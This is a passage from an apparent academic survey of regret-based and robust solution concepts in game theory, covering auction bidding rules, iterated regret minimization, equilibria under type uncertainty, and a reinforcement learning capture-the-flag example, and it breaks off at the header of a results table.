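In real auctions, bidders seldom know what the object is worth to the others. Kasberger and Schlag (2022), in *Robust Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, surveyed academic economists and professional consultants who work on auctions. Of the 27 who replied, 19 had been asked to advise on a first-price auction or bid in one. Most found auction theory useful as qualitative guidance, but only one suggested modelling equilibrium behaviour to find a bid. Most said that the other bidders' values, beliefs and bids posed serious or substantial problems.

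Kasberger and Schlag ask what a bidder should do if she knows her own value v but has no theory of how the others bid. If she bids b and the highest rival bid is 0, she has overpaid by b. If the highest rival bid is just above b, she has missed a gain of v − b. Her largest possible loss is smallest when these two losses are equal, so she should bid v/2. If she is sure that the highest rival bid will be at least L, the most she can overpay is b − L, so she should bid (v + L)/2.

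A bid's loss is measured here against the best bid for someone who knows only the distribution of the others' bids, whereas Renou and Schlag measure it against the best bid for someone who knows the bids themselves. The two measures give the same answer in this case, but not in general.

A bidder who values the object at v and bids v/2 can have regret of up to v/2. Randomizing the bid would reduce the highest expected regret to v/e, about 37 per cent of v. But Kasberger and Schlag exclude randomized bids because they are hard to justify to others and because a bidder may not want to submit the bid that was drawn.

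They prefer to narrow the belief set. In one version, each rival independently has at least a 15 per cent chance of drawing a bid uniformly between L and v, and may otherwise do anything, including coordinating with the others. With L = 0, the recommended bid is about 52 per cent of the bidder's value with two bidders and 68 per cent with five. The recommended bid rises with the number of bidders because the chance that all the rivals bid low falls.

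Kasberger and Schlag tested these rules on data from a laboratory experiment and from timber auctions. The table shows the average loss against the bids that people actually made, as a percentage of the most a bidder could have earned:

| | Laboratory, value distributions unknown | Timber auctions with loggers only |
|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 7.9 | 6.6 |
| Bid of (v + L)/2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Rule with 15 per cent independent bids | 3.8 | 1.0 |
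| Bayes–Nash equilibrium bids | – | 1.2 |

In the timber auctions, the rule with independent bids does about as well as equilibrium bidding, and bidders don't have to know the distribution of values to use it. Kasberger and Schlag chose the 15 per cent before looking at the data, and anything from 10 to 20 per cent would have worked about equally well. However, they had to estimate the loggers' values from other auctions. The results support the rule as advice, but they are not evidence that people minimize loss. Bids were typically higher than the best bid in the laboratory and lower in the timber auctions.

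Kumar and Mouchtaki improve on the bid of v/2 for an advertiser who takes part in thousands of auctions. Her value v varies between auctions, and her rivals know at most its distribution. Bidding v/2 protects her against rivals who could adjust their bids to her exact value each time. If her values are uniform between 0 and 1, her highest expected regret from bidding v/2 is 0.25, which is 66 per cent more than necessary. Under Kumar and Mouchtaki's best rule, she bids only about 0.11 when her value is 0.5, and 0.45 when it is 1.

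This approach also avoids the objection to randomizing. A bidder whose value is the same every time has to randomize to minimize her maximum regret. But if her value varies continuously, even slightly, she can use a fixed bid for each value, because the variation already makes her bids unpredictable to others.

Kasberger and Woodward (2025), in *Bidding in multi-unit auctions under limited information*, consider auctions of many identical units, such as those for government debt and electricity. Gretschko and Mass (2024), in *Worst-Case Equilibria in First-Price Auctions*, still use an equilibrium concept but assume that bidders know only the mean of their rivals' values. Their worst-case equilibrium is essentially unique, and the object always goes to the bidder who values it most. The regret equilibrium of the pricing game does not guarantee this when the bidders' values differ. In the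 example with costs of 0 and 0.5, which correspond to values of 1 and 0.5, the price ranges overlap, so the bidder with the lower value sometimes wins.

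## Iterated regret minimization

A minimax regret equilibrium requires each player's belief set to contain what the others actually do. Halpern and Pass drop this condition. Each player starts by treating every strategy of the others as possible and discards their own strategies that do not minimize maximum regret. All players then repeat this in the smaller game that remains. Since no belief has to be correct, the result is not an equilibrium, and a player who learned what the others were doing might well want to change strategy.

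### The procedure

Regret is defined as before, but it is recalculated in each round using only the remaining strategies, both the player's own and the other players'. All players simultaneously keep only their strategies with the lowest maximum regret and delete the rest. The procedure ends when no player can delete any more strategies.

Halpern and Pass prove that at least one strategy always survives for each player. If a player has an action that is a best reply to everything the other players might do, only such actions survive, so players defect in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Most of their examples allow only pure strategies.

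### The traveler's dilemma

Their main example is a game that the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994. An airline has damaged two travelers' identical luggage, and each must claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, both receive that amount. Otherwise the airline pays each traveler the lower claim, adding a bonus of 2 dollars for the one who made it and deducting a penalty of 2 dollars from the other.

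The best reply to any claim above 2 is to claim one dollar less, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to claim 2. This is also the only rationalizable outcome.

To find the regret of a claim s, suppose the other traveler claims m:

- If m is below s, she gets m − 2. Claiming m − 1 would have brought m + 1, so her regret is 3. (If m is 2, she cannot undercut it, and her regret is 2.)
- If m equals s and is above 2, undercutting would have brought 1 more.
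- If m is above s, she gets s + 2 and could have had m + 1, so her regret is m − 1 − s. This is highest when m is 100.

Her maximum regret is therefore the larger of 3 and 99 − s. The Nash claim of 2 has a maximum regret of 97. The lowest possible maximum regret is 3, which every claim from 96 to 100 achieves.

The second round considers only these five claims. Each cell gives her regret:

| Her claim | Other claims 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 | Highest |
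|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **96** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **97** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **98** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **99** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **100** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Only 97 survives, because the first round removed 95, the best reply to 96. Without 95, a traveler who claims 97 and is undercut by a claim of 96 has a regret of 2 instead of 3. Both travelers get 97, although either could have had 98 by claiming 96 while the other claimed 97.

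Nash equilibrium predicts a claim of 2 whatever the size of the bonus, but iterated regret minimization predicts lower claims as the bonus rises. With a bonus and penalty of p, being undercut can cause a regret of 2p − 1, so a larger p makes high claims riskier. For p between 2 and 48, the first round leaves the claims from 100 − 2p to 100, and the second leaves only 101 − 2p, which is 81 when p is 10 and 51 when p is 25. Claims in experiments also tend to fall as the bonus rises.

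The only claim to survive is 3 from p = 49 to p = 96, and 2 survives only when p is at least 97. A claim of 3 has a regret of 96 if the other traveler claims 100 and of p if the other claims 2, while a claim of 2 has a maximum regret of 97. Halpern and Pass mistakenly state that 2 is the only claim to survive once p reaches 50.

### What randomizing changes

With a bonus of 2, a traveler can get her maximum regret below 3 by randomizing. In Halpern and Pass's example, she claims 100 with probability 1/2, 99 with probability 1/4, and so on, halving the probability each time. They show that no mixture brings her maximum regret down to 2.9, and that under the best mixture she claims 90 or less with probability at most 1/3.

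The gain from mixing is in fact far smaller than that bound suggests. Let F(m) be the probability that she claims m or less. For m of 3 or more, her expected regret against a claim of m is

3 − 2F(m) − F(m − 1) + [F(2) + … + F(m − 2)].

To keep her regret below 3 when m is 3, she must sometimes claim 2 or 3. But low claims add to her regret against higher claims, and she can offset that increase only if F grows roughly exponentially. Since F cannot exceed 1 at the highest claim, it must be tiny at the lowest claims, and the best mixture lowers her maximum regret by less than a billionth. Halpern and Pass believe that only one mixture is best. If so, the procedure stops after one round, and the travelers randomize their claims instead of both choosing 97.

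The change matters more in a lopsided version of matching pennies:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **b** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

With pure strategies, player 1 keeps only a, whose maximum regret is 40, against 280 for b. Player 2's actions are tied at 40. In the second round, player 2 considers only the case where player 1 plays a, and so plays b. The resulting outcome, (a, b), is the most common in experiments. If the players can mix, player 1 plays a with probability 7/8 and player 2 plays each action with probability 1/2. The first round then leaves each player a single strategy, so player 2 cannot respond to player 1's preference for a. The procedure predicts better here if it excludes mixed strategies, but Halpern and Pass give no general reason for excluding them.

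### The centipede game

The four-move centipede game from the section on sequential games shows how regret can sustain cooperation. Player 1 gets 2 by stopping at once, and both players do better if the game lasts until the end. Her regrets are:

| Player 1's plan | Player 2 stops at move 2 | Player 2 stops at move 4 | Player 2 never stops | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop at move 1** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
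| **Stop at move 3** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Never stop** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1's regret is only 1 if she continues too long but can reach 4 if she stops too early, so she never stops. Player 2's maximum regret is 2 if he plans to stop at move 2 and 1 under any other plan. In the second round he knows that she will continue, so he stops at move 4. She gets 3 and he gets 5, compared with 2 and 0 in Nash equilibrium. Under ambiguity, by contrast, players continued only if they were optimistic.

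How long they cooperate depends on the payoffs. In one of Halpern and Pass's versions, a player who stops in round t gets t, and the other gets t minus a penalty. With 20 rounds and a penalty of 4, player 1 stops in round 17. With 21 rounds and a penalty of 5, the first step of deletion leaves several late stopping points for each player, and the second removes none of them. How precise the prediction is thus depends on whether the numbers are odd or even, which is hard to defend as a claim about behaviour.

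Regret in this game also includes losses that the player would never observe. If player 1 stops at once, she does not find out whether player 2 would have continued. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026), in *Regret in Games*, make regret depend on the player's beliefs in such cases. In their example, a player can take 2 or enter a game that pays her 5 or −1, depending on the other player. If she takes the 2, she feels regret only if she thinks the 5 had a probability above 1/2. Halpern and Pass would assign her a maximum regret of 3 whatever she believes. *Regret in Games* therefore weakens the suggestion that people follow Halpern and Pass's rule to avoid feeling regret, but it does not refute the rule as one that uses regret only to compare strategies.

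### Bargaining and prices

In the Nash bargaining game, two players each demand a whole number from 0 to 100. Each gets their demand if the two add up to at most 100, and nothing otherwise. Every division of the 100 is a Nash equilibrium. A demand of x has a regret of 100 − x if the other player demands 0, and of x − 1 if the other demands 101 − x, which is just too high. The larger of these regrets is smallest when x is 50 or 51. In the second round, only these two demands remain, and 51 gets nothing against 50, so both players demand 50.

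This result requires payoffs proportional to money but no assumption about fairness. Halpern and Pass note that otherwise the surviving demands may add up to more or less than 100. For instance, if the utility of x dollars is √x, both players demand 26 and leave 48 unclaimed. If it is x², both demand 71 and get nothing.

In their version of price competition, two firms with no costs can sell 100 units at any whole-dollar price up to $200. In a pure Nash equilibrium, neither firm charges more than $2. A firm that charges n can miss out on up to 100(199 − n) in profit by charging too little, or up to 100(n − 2) by charging slightly too much. Prices of $100 and $101 minimize the larger of these amounts, and a second round of regret minimization leaves only $100. If the firms can randomize, they instead use roughly the price distribution for complete uncertainty described in the previous section,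 which here runs from about $74 to $200.

### Where the procedure does badly

In *Regret Minimization and Security Strategies*, Apt points out that the procedure can eliminate every Nash equilibrium, as it does in the first round of the traveler's dilemma. The players gain from this in the traveler's dilemma, but not in the battle of the sexes. There, player 1's maximum regret is 1 for U and 2 for D, so she plays U, the strategy for the outcome she prefers. Player 2 likewise plays R, and with pure strategies they end up at (U, R), where both get 0.

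In symmetric games with two actions and two matching equilibria, the procedure selects the risk-dominant one. With more actions it can lead players to the worst equilibrium. Halpern and Pass give a symmetric game whose three-action version has these payoffs for the row player:

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **a₂** | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| **a₃** | 0 | −2 | 3 |

Matching on any action is a Nash equilibrium, and matching on a₃ is best for both players. But a₃ has a regret of 4 against a₂, while the other two actions have a maximum regret of 3, so the first round deletes a₃. The second round deletes a₂ for the same reason, leaving both players with a payoff of 1. In another version with twenty actions, the players get 2 each when the best equilibrium would give each of them more than a million. Playing the action from that equilibrium is risky, since a player loses over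 half a million if the opponent plays one step lower. But the later rounds make little sense as caution, because by the time the procedure compares a₂ with a₁, it has already eliminated the payoff that made coordination attractive.

Iterated regret minimization has a different weakness in repeated games. In the twice-repeated prisoner's dilemma discussed earlier, always defecting has a maximum regret of 2, while any plan that begins with cooperation has a maximum regret of at least 4. The regret of 4 arises against an opponent who defects first and then cooperates only if the player has defected. Halpern and Pass prove that regret-minimizing players defect throughout a repeated prisoner's dilemma of any length, and they call this kind of opponent extremely unreasonable.

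Halpern and Pass therefore let players begin with a smaller set of strategies. Suppose each player considers only strategies that copy the other's last move for some number of rounds and then defect for good. With the same payoffs and at least four rounds, the players now cooperate until the last round. The choice of starting set reverses the prediction, and Halpern and Pass acknowledge that they need a better account of where such a set comes from.

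The order of deletion matters too, as another of Apt's examples shows:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **B** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

T and R minimize maximum regret, so deleting B and L together leaves (T, R). If player 2 deletes L first, player 1 compares T and B only against R and deletes T, which leaves (B, R). The rule that all players delete at once is therefore an additional assumption, unlike in repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies, which gives the same result in any order.

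### Why trust others only in the second round?

In the first round, a player allows for anything the others might do. In the second, she assumes that they minimize regret, which raises the question of why she did not assume this from the start.

Common knowledge that players minimize regret cannot justify the iterated procedure, because a traveler who knew that the other would claim 97 would claim 96. The usual argument from common knowledge works for rationalizability because a strategy that is not a best reply to any belief does not become one when some of the others' strategies are ruled out. Minimax regret lacks this property, called monotonicity, since the second round rejects 96 although it is the best claim against 97. *On the equivalence between iterated application of choice rules and common belief* (Trost, 2019) includes monotonicity among the conditions under which repeatedly applying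 a choice rule is equivalent to common belief that everyone follows it.

Halpern and Pass instead give each player a ranked series of beliefs. Her primary belief is that the others may do anything. Her secondary belief, which she regards as infinitely less likely, is that they minimize regret given the same primary belief. Her third belief, less likely still, is that they reason one step further. She first minimizes her regret under the primary belief, then breaks any ties by minimizing regret under the secondary belief, and so on. Halpern and Pass prove that only one series of beliefs fits this description, and that the strategies a player can choose under it are exactly those that survive iterated regret minimization.

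On this account, the traveler's beliefs about the other traveler never change. Five claims are equally good when the other traveler might claim anything, and the slight chance that he minimizes regret breaks the tie in favour of 97. She does not undercut to 96 because she is far from sure that he will claim 97.

The drawback is that a player's belief in the others' rationality can only break ties. Halpern and Pass compare the beliefs in their model to the cognitive hierarchy model, in which fewer people reason at each higher level, but they concede that the numbers fall less steeply there. If a player thought rational play even moderately likely, that belief should sometimes outweigh a small difference in regret under her primary belief. In the traveler's dilemma with randomization, an advantage of less than a billionth would override anything she believes about a rational opponent.

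In the second round, tie-breaking also gives a player a reason to focus on the others' surviving strategies, but no reason to ignore her own discarded ones. A traveler who claims 97 when the other claims 96 could still have claimed 95. If she counts that alternative, her regret is 3, all five claims from 96 to 100 remain tied, and the procedure stops there.

A formal model by Cui, Luo and Sim (2013) ran into this problem. Its possible worlds are combinations of strategies, and each player knows only her own. A player is rational in a world if no other strategy of hers has a lower maximum regret. Someone then publicly announces that all the players are rational, which eliminates every world where this is false, and repeats the announcement until nothing changes. Cui and colleagues reported that two announcements lead to 97. Bobbio (2017), in *A plausibility model for Iterated Eliminating Regret-Dominated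 Strategies algorithm*, found that they had recalculated regret in the smaller game, although their definitions keep the original regrets. Applied as written, the model stops at 96 to 100. (Bobbio says that this takes 94 announcements, but one is enough.)

Bobbio also objected to eliminating worlds, because a player might later change her beliefs. His alternative ranks worlds by plausibility. When a player learns that the players are rational, the worlds where this is true move to the top and the others stay below them, so later evidence can restore a strategy she had dismissed. *A Plausibility Model for Regret Games* (Bobbio and Cui, 2018) corrected the earlier mistake by recalculating regret after each elimination. The resulting model matches Halpern and Pass's procedure, and its players end up with common belief in rationality. But "rational" now means not choosing a strategy that does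 worse when compared only with the surviving strategies, and the model does not explain why a player should ignore the eliminated ones when she calculates regret.

### Games on graphs

*Iterated Regret Minimization in Game Graphs* (Filiot, Le Gall and Raskin, 2010) extends the procedure to games in which two players take turns moving a token along the edges of a graph. Each edge has a cost for each player, and each player wants to reach a target at low cost. In the paper's five-round centipede game, players who use iterated regret minimization continue to the last round, with costs of 1 and 3, while in Nash equilibrium they stop immediately, with costs of 5 and 7.

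Working backwards is not enough to solve these games, because a player's regret depends on what she has already turned down. Suppose she must choose between a guaranteed cost of 3 and a route that costs 0 or 4, depending on her opponent. If she has turned down nothing earlier, the guaranteed cost has a regret of 3 and the risky route a regret of 1. But if she earlier passed up a path that might have cost 0, the risky route's regret rises to 4 while the other stays at 3, so she should take the guaranteed cost. Filiot and colleagues therefore record the best alternative a player has passed up at each point.

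If the graph is a tree, their algorithm completes the full procedure in time quadratic in the tree's size. For graphs with cycles and strictly positive costs, they first unfold the graph into a tree, and the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the graph and its largest cost. They left open the case in which some edges have zero cost, where a player can go round a loop any finite number of times without raising her minimal regret.

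## Uncertainty about opponents' types and payoffs

A player may know how each type of opponent would behave but not which type she faces. A player's type is his private information, such as how much an object at auction is worth to him. A bidder may know how a rival's bid depends on that value without knowing the value itself. A strategy assigns an action, possibly mixed, to each type, so if the probabilities of the types are unknown, the probabilities of the actions are too.

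The benchmark is Bayes–Nash equilibrium, which goes back to Harsanyi's work in the 1960s. The players share a prior over types, and each type maximizes expected payoff given that prior and the others' strategies. The alternatives below keep the assumption that players know each other's strategies but drop the single shared prior.

### A friend or a rival

Suppose player 1 has her usual payoffs in the coordination game, which are 2 at (U, L), 1 at (D, R) and 0 otherwise. Player 2 is either a friend, who has the same payoffs, or a rival, who gets 1 if the two players fail to match and 0 if they match. Only player 2 knows which he is. Let x be the probability that player 1 plays U. A friend prefers L if x is above 1/3 and R if it is below. A rival prefers R if x is above 1/2 and L if it is below.

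If both types are equally likely, there is one Bayes–Nash equilibrium. Player 1 plays U, a friend plays L and a rival plays R.

An ex-post equilibrium needs no prior, because each player's strategy must be a best reply whatever the others' types are. An example is bidding one's true value in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Many games, including this one, have no such equilibrium. Against a known rival, the only equilibrium has x = 1/2. But a friend would then play L, and her best reply to him would be U for certain, not x = 1/2.

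Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas proposed a weaker concept, the robust-optimization equilibrium, in 2006. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (Crespi, Radi and Rocca, 2020) describes players in this equilibrium as maximizing their worst-case payoff over everything they do not know, which may include their own payoffs. In one such equilibrium of the example, player 1 plays U with probability 1/3, a friend plays R and a rival plays L. Her expected payoff is 2/3 against either type. The friend is indifferent at x = 1/3, so R is one of his best replies.

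Under Hyafil and Boutilier's minimax regret equilibrium, from *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, she compares her payoff against each type with the best she could get against that type's strategy. Her regret is 2(1 − x) against a friend who plays L and x against a rival who plays R. Her maximum regret is smallest when these are equal, at x = 2/3, where L and R are the types' best replies. This is the only minimax regret equilibrium, and in it both types do the opposite of what they did under the worst-case rule.

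In *Compromise, Don't Optimize*, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2020) allow each player a set of priors. A player's loss under a prior is the highest expected payoff she could have obtained minus her actual expected payoff, and she minimizes her largest loss across the priors. If each prior puts probability 1 on a single type and players choose simultaneously, the result is Hyafil and Boutilier's equilibrium. Adding the priors in between changes nothing, because the loss is convex in the prior and so is highest at one end of the range. A narrower range can change a player's choice. Suppose player 1 thinks the probability of a friend is between 0.2 and 0.5. Her loss is 0.4x at the lower end and 0.5(1 − x) at the upper end, so she minimizes the larger loss by choosing x = 5/9.

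| Concept | Probability of U | Friend plays | Rival plays | Her payoff against a friend | Her payoff against a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes–Nash, equal probabilities | 1 | L | R | 2 | 0 |
| Ex-post | none exists | – | – | – | – |
| Robust | 1/3 | R | L | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Minimax regret | 2/3 | L | R | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Compromise, 0.2 to 0.5 | 5/9 | L | R | 10/9 | 4/9 |

An ex-post equilibrium is also an equilibrium under the robust, regret and compromise criteria, because a strategy that is best in every state has the highest guaranteed payoff and no regret.

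Unlike Renou and Schlag's, these concepts compare a player's payoff with the payoff from her best reply to her opponent's mixed strategy, so a known opponent's randomizing does not by itself cause regret.

### Existence, and what happens when worst cases tie

Hyafil and Boutilier prove that every finite game of this kind has a minimax regret equilibrium in mixed strategies, though it may have none in pure strategies. Nehama (2016), in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model*, proves the same for worst-case players. Yaron Azrieli and Roee Teper showed in 2011 that, if preferences are continuous and monotone, an equilibrium exists in every game exactly when all players are averse to uncertainty, meaning that a mixture of two strategies is never worse than both of them. An optimist who judges each strategy by its best state may strictly prefer either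 pure action to any mixture, so a game that requires mixing, like matching pennies, may have no equilibrium.

For worst-case players, the more common problem is too many equilibria. In Nehama's example, two people want to meet at one of four places along a street. Each lives at one of these places, prefers to meet near home and does not know where the other lives. If the other person's choice depends at all on where he lives, no place guarantees a meeting, so every choice has the same worst case and a worst-case player may choose any of them. More than 96 per cent of all pure strategy combinations are equilibria, including one in which each person goes to the end of the street farther from home.

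Nehama's MINthenMAX rule breaks such ties by comparing the best cases. If the other person goes to one end of the street or the other, either end offers some chance of meeting him, so each person goes to the nearer end. The rule also removes a second robust equilibrium of the friend-and-rival game, in which player 1 plays U with probability 1/2, a friend plays L, and a rival plays L with probability 1/3. Playing U with any probability x of at least 1/3 guarantees her 2/3, but playing U for certain would give her 2 against a friend. A MINthenMAX player would therefore switch to U, and the rival would respond with R.

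Breaking ties by the second-worst case can make a choice depend on irrelevant details about the opponent. Suppose action U yields 2 against a friend and 0 against a rival, while D yields 0 against a friend and 1 against a rival. Both have a worst case of 0, and the second-worst payoff favours U. Now split the rival into two types that differ only in whether they like football. The payoffs become 2, 0, 0 for U and 0, 1, 1 for D, so the second-worst payoff favours D. Nehama rules this out with an axiom much like Milnor's column duplication. Together with symmetry between states and a preference for higher payoffs, this axiom implies that only the worst and best outcomes can matter. Of the ways to break the worst-case rule's ties that satisfy all three axioms, MINthenMAX is the finest.

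With this tie-breaker, an equilibrium may not exist. In Nehama's counterexample, T always gives player 1 a payoff of 0, while B gives her −1 against L and 1 against R. L always gives player 2 a payoff of 0. R gives his first type a payoff of 1 against T and −2 against B, and his second type a payoff of 2 against T and −1 against B. In the only worst-case equilibrium, player 1 plays T with probability 2/3, the first type mixes equally and the second plays R. All her strategies then have a worst-case payoff of 0, but B would give her 1 against the second type, so under the tie-breaker she must play B with certainty. Both types would respond with L, and she would want T again. The tie-breaker violates Azrieli and Teper's continuity requirement, because T would become her unique choice if the first type played L slightly more often.

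### Firms that do not know demand or costs

Two firms with no production costs sell at a price of *a* minus their total output. Their best estimate of *a* is 1, but it could be anything from 0.8 to 1.2. If they knew that *a* was 1, each would produce 1/3. Robust firms, which maximize their worst-case profit, act as if *a* were 0.8 and produce 0.267 each. If *a* turns out to be 1, either firm could have earned 0.01 more by producing more while the other's output stayed the same.

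Crespi and colleagues call this forgone profit the opportunity cost of uncertainty. They prove that if ε equals this cost, every robust equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the game without uncertainty, meaning that no player could gain more than ε by deviating. Conversely, some form of uncertainty turns any ε-Nash equilibrium into a robust equilibrium. That gives a reason for tolerating small losses but, as with Klibanoff's belief sets, a modeller who chooses the uncertainty after seeing how the players behave can explain too much. The form of uncertainty matters as well as its size. One of their duopolies has a single, symmetric equilibrium without uncertainty, but the robust game has several, some asymmetric.

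Firms in a compromise equilibrium produce 1/3 each in the same market. Each loses at most 0.01, whether a is 0.8 or 1.2, while a robust firm would lose 0.04 if a were 1.2. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk find that output rises slightly when the slope of demand is also uncertain. If the intercept and slope may each be 5 per cent above or below the estimate, output rises by 0.25 per cent, and the largest loss is about 1 per cent of monopoly profit.

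Price competition is softer when firms don't know their rivals' costs. Suppose a firm with no costs faces demand of 1 − p, and its rival's cost is between 0 and 0.5. The firm charges 0.146 to balance two possible losses. If the rival charges just under that, the firm loses sales worth 0.125. If the rival has the highest cost, it charges 0.5, and the firm misses out on 0.125 by charging too little. Each loss is half of what a monopolist would earn. If costs are known to within 5 per cent of 0.25, the largest loss is between 6 and 7 per cent of monopoly profit. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk give about 1 per cent, because they leave out the factor that scales demand. They also report that maximin firms would shut down in this market unless the modeller added further assumptions.

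The same balancing gives simple rules for sharing the cost of a public good. Suppose people offer contributions, and a project goes ahead if the total covers its cost. If the total falls just short, a person who values the project at v and offered y loses the v − y she could have gained by offering slightly more. If the others had already offered enough, she loses the y she didn't need to contribute. Offering v/2 balances these losses. If the organizer returns any surplus in equal shares, she loses less by offering too much, so each of n people offers nv/(2n − 1), which is 2v/3 for two people. Refunds also reduce the largest welfare loss from abandoning a worthwhile project, from the full cost of the project to (n − 1)/n of it.

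### Inspection and trade

Compromise equilibrium also covers games with several moves. Players update each prior separately by Bayes' rule and use consistent planning.

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk give the example of a used-car market. Suppose, with numbers that fit their conditions, that a seller can keep a car or offer it at a price of 10. A good car is worth 12 to the buyer and a bad one is worth nothing to him, while both are worth nothing to the seller. The buyer can ask for an inspection, which costs him 1 and the seller 4, and then buys only if the car is good. If the buyer is a Bayesian who thinks that half of all cars are good, owners of bad cars offer them with probability 1/9, and he inspects with probability 5/7.

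Suppose the buyer's priors include certainty that the car is good and certainty that it is bad. In the compromise equilibrium, owners never offer bad cars, yet the buyer inspects with a probability between 5/7 and 9/10. Under any prior that gives a good car positive probability, Bayes' rule implies that an offered car is certainly good. The rule does not apply if he was certain that the car was bad, because nobody would then have offered it, so he can keep some doubt. The outcome would change only slightly without that extreme prior. If his lowest prior probability of a good car were 1 per cent, owners would offer about 0.5 per cent of bad cars, and he would inspect with probability 5/7.

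Play departs further from the Bayesian prediction when an object is worth the same unknown amount to buyer and seller. Under Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's no-trade theorem, Bayesians with a common prior have nothing to gain from trading it, because one side's willingness to trade is evidence that the trade is bad for the other. In Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's version, each side learns only a range for the value. If the seller learns that it is between 0.4 and 0.6, she asks for 0.6. A buyer who has learned that it is between 0.5 and 0.8 accepts, because he could lose at most 0.1 by buying but could miss a gain of 0.2 by refusing. He can infer from the price only that the value is at least 0.2. But the two ranges together imply that the object is worth at most 0.6, so he cannot gain from the purchase.

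Nehama finds a different effect when each side has its own value for the object. Suppose the buyer's value is between 20 and 40 and the seller's is between 10 and 30. Each names a price, and they trade at the average of the two if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. With a single equilibrium price, some types always stay out. Under MINthenMAX there is also an equilibrium with two prices, 15 and 35, in which every type takes part. A buyer with a value of 30 cannot guarantee himself a gain, but he names 15 in case the seller's value is low enough for her to accept it.

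### Players who act as if they disagree

The saddle-point argument for minimax regret gives each player a least favourable prior, which can differ between players. *Non-Cooperative Games with Uncertainty* (Konczer, 2025) includes these priors in the definition of equilibrium. In its extended equilibrium, each player maximizes expected payoff under her own prior, and that prior maximizes her expected regret. A fixed-point argument like Nash's shows that every finite game has such an equilibrium.

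His example has two generals, an attacker and a defender, who each choose a route over the hills or through the valley. In calm weather, the defender wins if both choose the same route. A storm destroys any attacker in the hills but changes nothing in the valley. Neither general can predict the weather. In the only extended equilibrium, the defender guards the hills with probability 0.293, and the attacker goes there with probability 0.586. The defender acts as if calm weather had probability 0.707 and the attacker as if it had probability 0.414, so each gives more weight than the other to the weather that hurts him.

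No common prior produces these strategies. Under a common prior, the defender would guard the hills as often as the attacker chose the valley, but here the probabilities are 0.293 and 0.414. The generals' estimates of their chances of winning are 0.586 and 0.293, which add up to 0.879, although one of them must win. Konczer calls the gap a "perceived price of uncertainty".

He also proves that no player's equilibrium prior puts probability 1 on a single state, unless she has a strategy that is best in every state. If it did, she would choose a best reply to that state and have no regret there. Since the prior maximizes regret, she would have no regret in any other state, so her strategy would be best in every state. An equilibrium prior may still give some states probability 0.

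Ambiguity aversion produces a similar kind of disagreement in Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji's sequential equilibrium, which uses an updating rule that keeps players to their plans. As Schlag and Zapechelnyuk describe the model, a player attaches weights to the possible priors and combines them using a concave function, so bad priors count for more than their weights alone imply. She needs a much more detailed view of her uncertainty than a player who has only a set of priors.

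Players with such preferences can behave in ways that expected utility with a common prior rules out. Suppose two players each choose between a sure 0.45 and a bet. Player 1's bet pays 1 in state 1, player 2's pays 1 in state 2, and each pays nothing otherwise. Both players give equal weight to two priors, under which state 1 has probability 0.1 or 0.9. Under any common prior, one of the states has probability at least 1/2, so at least one expected-utility player bets with certainty. If the players instead maximise the average of the square roots of their expected payoffs under the two priors, both bet with probability 2/7. Each acts as if the state that favours them had probability 0.45. An observer who assumed expected utility would have to conclude that they held different priors, although their beliefs are identical.

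### Computing the equilibria

Nehama shows that finding a worst-case equilibrium is PPAD-complete, as is finding a Nash equilibrium. The task is harder for a game's designer, because the designer may also be uncertain about the players' types.

Hyafil and Boutilier let the designer minimize regret too. Their algorithm starts with a few alternative designs, finds the best design against those, searches for the alternative that would make the designer regret that design most, adds it and repeats. In one example, an arbitrator must decide what happens to a painting that a divorcing couple own jointly, without using payments. Each spouse may be strongly or weakly attached to it. If only one reports a strong attachment, that spouse gets the painting with probability 0.73 and the other with probability 0.23, and the arbitrator burns it with probability 0.05. If both do, the probability of burning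 rises to 0.09. The threat of burning removes the benefit of exaggerating. The couple's total payoff falls short of the best possible by at most 27.7, on a scale where the painting is worth 100 to a strongly attached owner.

In *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, Aggarwal and How (2026) use machine learning for games that are too large to solve directly. In their version of capture the flag, three Blue agents search for a flag on the left, on the right or in the middle, and two Red agents, who know its location, defend it. Blue estimates the probabilities of these locations at 10, 35 and 55 per cent respectively. But Red may have chosen the location to mislead Blue, so Blue allows for any distribution in which the left has a probability of at most 15 per cent. It then minimizes its highest expected regret compared with knowing where the flag is.

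That benchmark is more demanding than Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's, which assumes knowledge only of the right prior. In the friend-and-rival game, when the probability of a friend is between 0.2 and 0.5, player 1 would play U with probability 2/3 under the more demanding benchmark, instead of 5/9.

Aggarwal and How prove that an equilibrium exists if payoffs are suitably concave and convex in the teams' strategies. They approximate one with a method that keeps a small pool of strategies for each team. The method solves a simplified problem over these pools, uses reinforcement learning to train new strategies against the result, and adds them to the pools.

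To test Blue's part of this method, they trained Blue against three fixed Red strategies under four objectives, and repeated everything 24 times with different starting networks. Capturing the flag was worth 1 to Blue and failing −1. The table shows Blue's worst-case regret over the allowed distributions under restricted regret minus its worst-case regret under each alternative, so a negative number means that restricted regret gave the lower value. An asterisk marks differences whose 95 per cent interval excludes zero.

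| Red's fixed strategy | Bayesian expected payoff | Regret over all distributions | Maximin over the allowed distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
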